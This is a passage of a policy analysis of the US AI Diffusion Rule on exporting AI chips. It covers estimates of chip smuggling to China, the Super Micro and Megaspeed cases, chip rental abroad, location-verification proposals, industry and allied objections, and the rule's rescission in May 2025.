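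The first method depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of about 25, guided by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply about 350,000 smuggled H100 equivalents, and 10 per cent would imply 2.8 million. The second method depends less on this guess, but it borrows much of its dealer model from CNAS, so the rough agreement between the two organisations is weaker confirmation than it looks. The low end is fairly solid because it is close to the total that prosecutors and reporters have already alleged, but the median estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

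### Super Micro, the Singapore servers and Megaspeed

The largest American prosecution concerns Super Micro Computer, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged several people connected with the company, including a co-founder. They allege that the defendants sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. According to Epoch AI, the indictment traces $510 million worth to China, all in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the buyer had nowhere to put so many servers, which a licensing officer could have asked about.

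Prosecutors in Singapore have relied on fraud law, accusing several companies and individuals of making false representations when they bought servers from Dell and Super Micro. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that the servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia. A fifth person faced 41 charges in November over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight H100s, as is common, they held about 7,300 chips in total. Four buyers using the rule's small-order exception could together have imported nearly as many in a year without a licence.

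Megaspeed, the third case, is a Singapore company founded in 2023 that rents out computing power. Epoch AI draws on a Bloomberg investigation, which found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI counted the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100 equivalents, because most seemed to be new B200s. Its model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

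The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the investigation, which is now criminal. The statement, issued on November 17, 2026, announced no charges.

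*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that gives a less flattering account of the handover. Nvidia's general counsel reportedly emailed the BIS agents in August 2025 and said a senior Commerce official had permitted the contact. The agents refused to meet him. The official told them to keep handling the case according to the rules, but some of their colleagues thought the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its investigation. The joint statement mentions none of this.

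The Megaspeed case became a public scandal in November 2026, when news broke that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and had left Megaspeed in August 2025. US officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which China has called a smear. AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reports that he resigned on November 12. These reports do not establish that the relationship affected Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Megaspeed says it takes its duties under US export law "extremely seriously".

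Other governments are still investigating. Malaysia is checking whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent imported hardware on to other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Singapore's inquiry began in February 2025 and concerns possible false declarations about server purchases. Greenwood and Cameron (2026) note in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore's government has said it has nothing to do with espionage.

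Whatever happened to the missing chips, the AI Diffusion Rule would have changed how BIS could respond. Because exports to Singapore and Malaysia didn't require a licence, Megaspeed remained free to buy chips while BIS investigated. Under the rule, its suppliers would have needed licences from May 15, 2025, and BIS could have delayed the applications on suspicion alone. The quota would also have limited shipments. If 40,000 of the missing chips were B200s, they amounted to about 1.4 billion TPP, nearly twice what Malaysia could receive under licence in three years. However, some of them may well have arrived before May 15, and the rule provided no way to recover those.

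### What BIS would have been able to see

BIS would normally have limited each license to the number of chips in the application's purchase order, and it could have compared the order with what it knew about the buyer's buildings and power supply. This comparison would have been a good test of a company like the one in the Super Micro indictment, if BIS staff had time to make it.

After delivery, the checks depended on how a buyer had obtained its chips. Approved data centre operators faced half-yearly inventories and inspections. Manufacturers that held chips only to build them into products had to keep a count for each facility and update it at least every six months. For everyone else, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) contains no general duty to report where chips are. BIS could have written such duties into individual licences, but small buyers did not need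 a licence, and their certificates recorded only their promises. The strictest checks therefore applied to large operators that had volunteered for them and had the most to lose by cheating.

Inspections can also be fooled. Allen describes smugglers who heard that inspectors were coming, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and put those numbers on other machines. An inspector who only reads labels would find nothing missing. To catch this, inspectors would have to arrive without warning or query the chips electronically.

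BIS also has few people to send. In 2024 its entire budget was about $190 million, and one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress has since raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026, which is still small compared with the trade BIS polices. Megaspeed alone imported hardware worth $4.6 billion. BIS also needs the host government's cooperation to inspect a foreign company, which Singapore gave in the Megaspeed case.

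Prosecutions can partly make up for this by deterring other smugglers. The Department of Justice counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since Donald Trump returned to office. But these cases usually come long after the chips have gone. In the Super Micro case, the servers that prosecutors traced to China had moved almost a year before the indictment.

### Thirty front companies

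The small-order exception, which let each buyer receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, would have been the easiest part of the rule to abuse. A smuggler who controlled 30 front companies in one country could have imported slightly more than that country's three-year quota in a single year. The allowance renewed every January, so the same companies could have done this twice more by the end of 2027.

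BIS would have struggled to catch this in time, because a seller had 30 days after the shipment to send BIS the buyer's certificate, and by then the chips could have been in Shenzhen. A buyer could also have avoided the advance notice that BIS wanted for large shipments by splitting its yearly allowance into nine deliveries.

At the roughly $25,000 per H100 that CSIS assumed, one company's allowance would have cost about $42 million. An order of that size from an unknown firm should make a seller curious, and a smuggler would need a plausible story, a bank and a delivery address for each front company. Smugglers would have needed about 280 front companies to move the 480,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. That would have taken much more work than using a single buyer in Malaysia, who could order any number of chips without a licence when BIS dropped the rule. The exception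 therefore left a large loophole, but a smaller one than the rule was meant to close.

Trump administration officials considered reducing the exception to about 500 H100s in the spring of 2025, according to press reports. A smuggler would then have needed 100 companies to match a country's quota in one year. This would have made cheating harder, but many universities and ordinary businesses would have needed licences again. BIS could instead have counted small orders towards the country quota, which would have capped the total but allowed smugglers to use up the honest buyers' share. Requiring the certificate before shipment would have been less burdensome, but it would have helped only if BIS had staff to check the owners.

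In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a whistleblower incentive programme at BIS, according to Senator Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Such incentives could work quite well against front companies, because BIS cannot easily tell from a certificate who owns a firm in Kuala Lumpur, but the firm's accountant or freight agent may know.

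### Renting instead of smuggling

A Chinese company that rented chips abroad did not need to smuggle them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software on an American server, as long as foreign users could not download it or receive its code. BIS kept this position until it restricted remote access in November 2026.

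The opinions made sense when the customer was a research group renting time on a computing grid. They were much less suited to controls meant to deny China computing power, because a developer can train the same model on a rented chip as on one it owns.

Nobody has published a reliable total of the chips Chinese companies rented abroad. Epoch AI left them out of its estimate of smuggled chips because renting was generally legal, so they would add to that figure. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported one deal in which INF Tech, a Shanghai company, gained the use of about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At about 36,000 TPP each, they were equivalent to some 5,200 H100s, more than a tenth of Indonesia's quota.

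The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted some of this renting, depending on how the provider had bought its chips:

| How the provider got its chips | Training a controlled model for a Chinese customer |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 licence exception | Forbidden without BIS's permission, under the buyer's certificate |
| Validated end user status | Forbidden without BIS's permission, under Supplement No. 10 |
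| Ordinary licence | No standard promise, though BIS could add a condition |
| Small-order exception | No promise in the certificate |

These promises covered only models trained with at least 10^26 operations. At the training speed assumed in earlier sections, INF Tech's chips would have needed about a year and a half to reach that threshold. By the previous section's estimate, training the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro took about a fifth as many operations. A Chinese developer could therefore have trained one of the best open models of 2026 on rented chips in a Tier 2 country, even if the provider kept every promise. It could also have rented chips to run its models for customers, a service BIS expressly allowed approved operators to offer.

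A Chinese developer that exceeded the threshold using a small provider would still have needed a licence to transfer the finished weights to China, unless it published them.

There is a case for tolerating rental, because the provider can cut off a customer, see roughly how much computing power it uses and answer questions from BIS. None of this is possible with chips smuggled to an unknown site in China. But the provider must know who its customer is and have a reason to care. The rule gave providers such a reason for the very largest training runs but placed few requirements on other rentals.

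### Checking where a chip is

A chip that can report its own location would make smuggling harder without requiring many inspectors. The method BIS suggested to national operators relies on the speed of light, which in optical fibre is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur sends a request to a chip and receives the reply 8 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 1,600 kilometres there and back. The chip must therefore be within 800 kilometres of the server and cannot be in southern China, which is more than twice as far away.

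A quick reply proves that the chip is near, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A slow reply may only mean that the network is bad. The test also has to establish which chip is replying, since otherwise a cheap computer left in Malaysia could reply on behalf of a server in Shenzhen. The usual solution is to give each chip a secret key and have it sign a fresh random number every time. The test does not show BIS who is using the chip, so it does nothing about rental.

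The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips, though not necessarily this kind. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that location signals are only one of several options and Commerce could settle for "periodic" on-site audits. She argues that audits must come at random or at very short notice because companies could otherwise prepare for them, and the serial-number trick suggests that she is right.

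In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him the company could do the tracking, although they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia had already said in December 2025 that it was building software to help data centre owners keep track of their chips, but the software is optional, and an owner who is smuggling chips would not switch it on.

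Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a built-in location feature could give attackers a new way into the systems that the chips run. A feature that only signs a number and sends it back gives attackers much less to exploit than one that lets an outsider change or disable the chip, but any added code can contain mistakes.

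The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that BIS otherwise has to choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese chips and generous approvals that allow large-scale diversion. BIS faced a similar choice in January 2025. Because it could not track individual chips, it limited how many could go to each country, and much of the burden would have fallen on honest buyers in Tier 2. With reliable location checks, BIS could have set higher quotas without raising the risk of smuggling, though it might still have wanted quotas to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest partners.

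In July 2026, the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, were expected to go into the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three chip bills, Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the final text. Even then, Commerce could take a year to impose the requirement. The House version applies it to chips as they are exported or transferred, so it would do little to find chips that are already missing.

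## Objections from governments and companies, and the replies

Companies began attacking the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS published it, because a draft had leaked. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024), Ken Glueck, executive vice president of the US cloud company Oracle, called the rule a worse idea than the Clipper chip, a 1990s plan to give the US government a way into encrypted phone calls. Governments joined the criticism on January 13, 2025, when the White House announced the rule. Nearly all the harm critics described was a forecast, and most of the replies were forecasts too, because BIS never enforced the rule.

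### Allies outside Tier 1

On the day of the announcement, the European Commission issued a *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. The two commissioners wrote that selling chips to the EU without limits was in America's own interest, and that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already complained to the Biden administration and planned to raise the matter with the Trump administration.

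BIS put 17 of the EU's 27 members in Tier 2. The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and of damage to the three countries' AI industries. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) added that the rule treated NATO allies unequally.

The rule's practical effect inside the EU would have been modest at first, because a country like Poland was unlikely to use up its quota soon. But it would have given an investor choosing between Warsaw and Berlin for a large data centre another reason to pick Berlin, and the single market is supposed to prevent that kind of division.

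BIS never explained why it left out particular allies. DIGITIMES reported suggestions that some countries were excluded because of their leaders' pro-Russian views, but that can hardly explain the exclusion of Poland or the Baltic states. In *America Last*, a later attack on the rule, Glueck (2025) noted that the leaked draft had listed 20 favoured partners and asked what Poland and Switzerland had done to fall off the list in two weeks.

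Two analysts who broadly supported the rule disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a Lawfare podcast recorded that week, Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND said that most of the world would carry on as usual. He said few countries had planned a cluster of 100,000 chips, and governments and businesses elsewhere already relied on American cloud companies. Janet Egan of CNAS agreed about the numbers but thought that how other countries saw the rule also mattered. She said countries that control a supply chain often decide who may have what, but normally do so in private.

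Writing for CSIS, Barath Harithas took Egan's side more forcefully. He argued that forbidding a country to compete breeds resentment in a way that telling it that it was never going to win does not. He expected a slow drift, with some Tier 2 countries building a modest set of their own AI technologies to depend less on Washington, rather than rebellion or defection to China.

Egan doubted that these governments would pay to move away from American technology. She pointed out that the United States and its partners had complained for eight or nine years about depending on China for critical minerals but had not changed their suppliers much. Advanced chips are harder to replace than minerals because more steps in their supply chain depend on only one or two companies. Her comparison is a good answer to the idea that countries could quickly abandon American technology. It is less reassuring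 about whether the same governments will cooperate on other things Washington wants, such as Dutch and Japanese restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China.

### India, Malaysia and the Gulf

India and Israel were among the partners that complained, according to *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025). India had the stronger practical case. The two Carnegie analysts thought that 50,000 H100s would cover much of the commercial demand in most countries, but that India would reach its quota quickly because of its size. Israel objected more to being ranked with countries that Washington trusted less.

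Malaysia's plans depended on being a major data centre host, and CSIS rejected the argument that the rule would hardly matter because most AI computing was in Tier 1. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes later investments by large cloud companies of more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. If half of that went on chips, at the $25,000 per H100 that CSIS assumed, it would buy about 420,000, nearly three times the three countries' combined quotas. But Chinese customers have reserved much of this capacity, on contracts of five to seven years, which shows why BIS was worried about the region. Some of the business that the rule threatened there was therefore with China, which it was meant to restrain.

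The Gulf states were in a different position because they had needed licences since 2023. BIS had negotiated the conditions privately, one deal at a time. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recall that the Biden administration took months to help broker an agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and never reached a broader one with the Emirati government. Heim argued that under the AI Diffusion Rule, Gulf companies would at least have known what BIS wanted from them, and approved operators would not have needed a licence for every shipment. But the Gulf states would also have faced a numerical limit for the first time.

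Heim conceded that Tier 1 was "a bit too rigid" and would have liked BIS to publish the conditions for joining it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted Washington to say openly that promotion was possible, but not to specify the terms, so that it kept its bargaining power. They also thought that saying so would make the policy look less like a plan to shut out the Global South permanently.

### Lost sales

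The companies argued mainly on commercial grounds. Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, wrote on January 13 that the rule would "rig market outcomes" and squander America's lead. He also objected that it would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs. He overstated this last point, because BIS had written an exception for powerful graphics cards that their makers do not sell for data centres. The Semiconductor Industry Association also protested, as Clarke reported in *Europe joins protests against Bidens’ AI chip sales restrictions*.

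Only Oracle estimated the size of the damage. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), Glueck wrote that BIS had shrunk the global chip market for US companies by 80 per cent. He cited a newspaper article but showed no calculation, and the figure is very hard to believe. Using data from SemiAnalysis, CSIS estimated that more than 75 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity was in Tier 1 countries, where Tier 1 companies could buy freely. Even if all sales to other countries had stopped, US companies would have lost closer to a quarter of the market. The 80 per cent figure is closer to the share of the world's countries that were in Tier 2, which Glueck counted as 143 out of about 185.

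The rule would still have allowed sales to Tier 2. If all 143 countries had used their full quotas, they could have bought about 7 million H100s over three years, worth roughly $180 billion at CSIS's price, not counting small orders and approved data centres. Most would have bought very few, so the lost sales depended on perhaps half a dozen countries with large plans, and on how many of their data centre operators BIS approved.

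In a better-known calculation, Glueck divided a universal operator's 25 per cent limit for Tier 2 by its 7 per cent limit for any one Tier 2 country, got 3.57, and wrote that the rule shrank 143 countries to three and a half. This is true only of an operator that uses the full 7 per cent in each country it chooses. One that put 1 per cent of its chips in each of 25 countries would also have complied, and different operators could have chosen different countries. The limits would have restricted the size of a company's largest foreign sites more than the number of countries it could serve.

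His objection to using percentages at all was stronger. He argued that a given number of chips in a country is either dangerous or not, yet a company could earn the right to send more of them abroad by installing video game chips in Texas. Percentages make little sense as a way to prevent smuggling, but they make more sense as a way to keep most AI computing in the United States, which BIS also wanted. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accepted the overall limits for that reason but would have dropped the 7 per cent limit because they thought it added little to security.

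In a discussion of where data centres would be built, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pointed out that chips and electrical equipment were so scarce that companies could not build everything they wanted both at home and abroad (*Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). This scarcity also bears directly on the sales forecasts. If Nvidia can sell every chip it can get made, it loses little when an order from Jakarta is refused, because a buyer in Ohio takes the chips sooner. The argument would fail once supply caught up with demand. Anthropic also had an interest in making it, since a company that needs huge amounts of computing gains when foreign buyers cannot compete for chips.

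### Whether Huawei could have filled the gap

Critics feared a lasting loss more than a temporary one. Breaking Defense (2025) cited the precedent of drones, where Chinese manufacturers arguably took over the world market after the United States restricted its own exports. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that something similar could happen with AI. According to Semafor (2025), he wrote that Beijing was already using the rule to tell other countries that they could not rely on the United States.

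That sales pitch works only if China has chips to sell. Drones are cheap to make, and China could make as many as the world wanted, but its leading AI chips come from Huawei, which cannot use the most advanced foreign factories or machinery. In January 2025, Heim estimated that the Ascend 910B, Huawei's best chip on the market, was at least four years behind Nvidia's chips and had worse software. He had checked Epoch AI's database of about 800 AI models and found that two of the roughly 250 with known hardware had used Huawei's chips. A colleague of his had searched for data centres outside China that ran on Chinese chips and found hardly any.

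Anthropic's submission compares a newer Huawei chip, the Ascend 910C, with Nvidia's GB200:

| | Ascend 910C | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second | 780 | 2,500 |
| Power (watts) | 750 | 1,200 |
| Chips needed to match a Tier 2 quota | 63,300 | 19,750 |
| Power those chips would draw (megawatts) | 47 | 24 |

The last two rows follow from the first two and the quota of 790 million TPP. They show that Glueck was right that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. A Gulf state with cheap electricity could accept a doubled power bill, but finding 63,300 chips was the bigger difficulty. Anthropic cited an estimate that only about one in five 910Bs came off the production line free of defects.

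In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. If all of them had been 910Cs, they would have matched the computing power of about 158,000 H100s, or the combined quotas of three Tier 2 countries. Chinese buyers smuggled in three times that much computing power in 2025, by the Epoch AI estimate in the previous section. If China has to smuggle in chips on this scale, it does not have many to export, though its government might still give up some to win an important customer.

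The critics were probably wrong about 2025. Their case is harder to dismiss for 2027, when the quotas would have been smallest relative to what frontier developers were using and Huawei would have had two more years to improve. Heim himself recommended rechecking the balance every six months or every year, but BIS had fixed the quotas through 2027.

Oracle also pointed to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model impressed the industry in January 2025. Glueck took R1 as a sign that customers who could not get American technology would turn to Chinese models on Chinese clouds. But DeepSeek had trained its models on American chips, including, according to Egan, about 2,000 Nvidia H800s for the model that preceded R1. Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying that the embargo on high-end chips was his main constraint. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim predicted that Chinese models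 would catch up with American ones in 2025 while the United States still had far more chips. A customer can download a Chinese model and run it on Nvidia hardware, so good Chinese models do not by themselves take sales from Nvidia.

### Whether the rule favoured the largest cloud companies

Heim did not deny that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would do well. He called the rule a "fantastic deal" for Microsoft, which could build almost anywhere once BIS had approved it. He admitted that new and smaller providers would find the security requirements harder to meet. But he considered some of this advantage desirable, because he trusted Microsoft more than a local operator to run a huge data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The position of Tier 1 computing providers is one of the main themes of his RAND paper, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, according to its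 introduction, which is copied in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*.

The problem for a Tier 2 government was that it could get American computing power but would have less control over it, because the chips would belong to a company that answered to the US government. Heim said Tier 2 customers would keep their access to AI, but he acknowledged that the rule would affect who had ultimate authority over the chips.

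Even the American cloud companies that were supposed to benefit from the rule complained. Smith had said in January that Microsoft was confident it could comply. By late February, eWeek reported, he wanted the Trump administration to remove the numerical limits and keep the security standards. Google warned against "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", according to Just Security. Oracle responded to the suggestion that BIS was protecting American cloud companies from foreign competition by saying that they did not need the help.

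The companies may have had different effects of the approval scheme in mind. It would have strengthened their position against newcomers, but it would also have raised their costs and limited where they could grow. Microsoft's request would have removed most of the limits while keeping most of the advantage. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft argued that a system of certified data centres would stop Chinese companies from renting chips through small providers in Asia and the Middle East that do little to check their customers. The system would also have sent those providers' honest customers to companies like Microsoft.

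Oracle had less to gain because its cloud business was much smaller than those of the three leaders, and the 7 per cent limit allowed a smaller company fewer chips in each country. Glueck also disputed that companies were ready to comply, writing that no data centre outside the United States met the FedRAMP High standard because one of its controls requires the site to be under US jurisdiction. BIS cannot have meant to enforce that control abroad, since it would have made a scheme for building abroad pointless, but companies could reasonably have asked for written confirmation before spending money on foreign sites. Heim's claim that the big providers already met the requirements was true of the services they sold to US agencies, but not necessarily of their data centres in Brazil or India.

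### Length, secrecy and timing

Glueck mocked the rule's acronyms and its length of 168 pages, down from more than 200 in the draft. His complaint had some basis, even if it was self-serving, because BIS often contradicted itself, for example about how much extra training a developer could add to an open model, or about who could expect a licence for closed weights. A lawyer could have worked around most of these conflicts by choosing the stricter reading, but small companies would have found that expensive.

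Oracle and Nvidia attacked the way BIS made the rule. Nvidia's Finkle said officials had drafted it in secret, and Oracle's Glueck said they had not consulted industry. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export control rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and wait for comments, so BIS could legally issue an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. Governments often have a good reason to skip advance comments on export controls, because a long public debate gives buyers time to stock up. That reason was weaker here, since BIS gave companies until May to comply and the draft had already leaked. Glueck wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and start again with a proposal, and wrote that no AI crisis was too urgent to wait 90 days.

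BIS changed some things after the leak. The draft Glueck saw in early January would have given companies 60 days, while the published rule gave them 120. Nobody outside the government can tell whether Oracle's complaint influenced the changes.

Publishing the rule a week before Trump took office looked to opponents like an attempt to limit his options. Egan said officials had worked on it for months and did not want to waste the effort, and that Trump would inherit a useful starting point for negotiations. Companies and allies who disliked the rule would have to propose something better, she said, and the new administration would not be blamed for it. Heim thought the timing also explained why the protests were so loud. Companies had objected more quietly to earlier controls because they knew the same officials would be in charge for years, but now they could try to influence a new team before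 it had made up its mind.

Egan's own worry was enforcement, since the rule would have given an already overstretched BIS most of the world to supervise.

### Proposals to keep the rule and change it

The public comments were more varied than the January headlines. Anthropic strongly supported the rule and asked for three changes: a way for countries with good security and export controls to move up a tier, a lower limit on small orders, and more money for BIS. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have had to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 chips from US companies. The agreement would have committed them to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

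Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI as early as late 2026 or 2027, and argued that controls would do the most good while Chinese chips were still far behind. It cited an Epoch AI analysis that American developers had been increasing their training compute fivefold a year since late 2021, and Chinese developers only threefold. At those rates the gap grows by about two-thirds every year. The figures support the view that the earlier controls on China had slowed its developers, though other causes are possible. They do not show how much quotas for India or Poland would have added.

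Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House before joining Anthropic, still made the broader argument after BIS stopped enforcing the rule. He told the Senate that there was no more significant factor within US control that could let China close the gap in AI (Chhabra, 2025).

Other commenters disagreed about what American leadership depends on. IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* treats computing power as the most promising way to steer advanced AI towards the United States and its partners. An author at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued instead that developers need users worldwide, because research depends on usage data that only those users can supply. The rule did not restrict foreigners' use of American chatbots, so this objection applies mainly where a shortage of local data centres would have made them slow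 or unavailable.

OpenAI proposed keeping the tiers but changing the test for admission, in a submission that Lehane (2025) sent to the White House on its behalf. More countries could have joined the top tier, which had no quotas, if they committed to "democratic AI principles" and used AI in ways that gave their citizens more freedom (Fortune, 2025). This would probably have satisfied Poland and Estonia. But a free country can still have lax customs enforcement, so BIS would still have needed some way to judge whether chips would leak to China.

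Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy tried to meet the diplomatic and commercial objections together. They suggested adding Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole EU to Tier 1, giving India a larger quota, and cutting the limit on small orders from 1,700 H100s to about 300. To allow for better chips, the lower limit would then have doubled every year for three years to about 2,400, more than BIS had originally allowed. It would therefore have hindered smuggling much less in the fourth year than in the first.

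They also explained why simply dropping the rule would not solve the problem. BIS had controlled exports to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, and smuggling had since appeared in Southeast Asia. If BIS extended the controls to Malaysia and Thailand, the smugglers might move to India or Latin America.

Congress was also divided, but not strictly along party lines. The Republican senator Ted Cruz predicted that the rule could end American dominance in AI. After the May decision, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Mike Rounds wrote to the secretaries of state and commerce to try to save parts of the rule. They asked that the replacement encourage companies to keep most of their computing power for training frontier models in the United States, and that it impose strong security requirements on data centres abroad.

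### What changed between January and May 2025

Investors reacted to the rule immediately, and shares in Nvidia, Super Micro and the software company Palantir fell on January 13 (Fortune, 2025). The one-day fall shows that investors expected some harm, or at least more uncertainty, but it doesn't show that any customer cancelled an order. Finkle wrote the same day that the rule was "already undercutting U.S. interests" but gave no example.

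Anthropic said in April that Chinese companies were stockpiling aggressively before the May 15 deadline. This is plausible, because buyers in much of Tier 2 could still order chips without a licence, but Anthropic gave no figure. The $16 billion of Chinese orders it mentioned were for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could sell to China until the Trump administration restricted it that April. Those buyers were trying to order before a different control took effect. The alleged shipments to China in the Super Micro case are dated April and May 2025, which fits a rush before the deadline. But smuggling was growing all through that year, and the buyers may not have been thinking about the AI Diffusion Rule.

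There is no comparable evidence of a data centre that moved or stalled because of the rule. The delays that annoyed Microsoft and G42 came from the 2023 controls. Smith described what Beijing was telling other governments, but he did not name one that bought Chinese chips as a result. Governments asked for better treatment, but BIS does not appear to have raised any country's quota.

Four months was a short time for any of these effects to appear. Companies plan data centres years ahead, the quotas had not yet limited anyone, and by March it was reasonable to expect Trump to change the rule. A sensible buyer in Kuala Lumpur would have ordered what it could before May 15 and waited to see what happened.

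## Repeal and the controls that followed, May 2025 to November 2026

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officers to ignore the rule in the meantime. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued, as companies and allies had since January, that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

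BIS promised one regulation to formalise the repeal and another to replace the rule. It gave no date for the replacement and did not indicate what would be in it, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025).

### Three guidance documents

BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day. One concerned Chinese companies renting chips abroad, a practice BIS had treated as outside its rules since 2009. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) determined that training AI models on advanced chips could help China and other arms-embargoed countries with military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a seller might need a licence if it knew that the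 buyer would train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve one of those purposes. The same applied to an operator that turned over chips it already had, and to any American who helped with the work.

The licence requirement was much narrower than it sounds because it depended on knowledge. A data centre in Malaysia could train a general chatbot for a Chinese developer without a licence, unless it knew of a military or weapons purpose. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that might support such purposes, even if they had not violated any rule.

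Another document listed warning signs of smuggling and questions for sellers to ask new customers, especially those outside a group of close US partners. BIS encouraged companies to ask these questions but did not require it. A customer's refusal to answer could also be a warning sign.

The last document was about Huawei. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids people to buy, sell or use an item if they know that someone broke the export rules in making or supplying it. BIS presumed that this applied to Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, because Huawei had probably needed American technology to produce them and had no licence for it. A company in Kuala Lumpur that bought Ascend chips openly could therefore face American penalties for using them. BIS advised buyers to confirm with the supplier that the necessary licences existed, and exempted only those who bought a chip to test its capabilities.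 Its first press release had gone further, stating that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but within days BIS softened this to a warning about risks.

Critics of the AI Diffusion Rule had feared that countries short of American chips would buy Huawei's. The Huawei guidance made such purchases riskier, and countries had less need for them after the quotas were repealed.

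### The unenforced rule stays in the regulations

The instruction to enforcement officers did not change the regulation, so for 18 months the EAR still contained the worldwide licence requirement, the country quotas, the conditions for approved data centres and ECCN 4E091. A Polish university that bought 2,000 H100s in a year still legally needed a licence, but companies relied on BIS's promise not to enforce the rule. A later administration could have withdrawn that promise, and the government usually has five years to seek a civil penalty, but it would have struggled to punish companies for relying on its own announcement.

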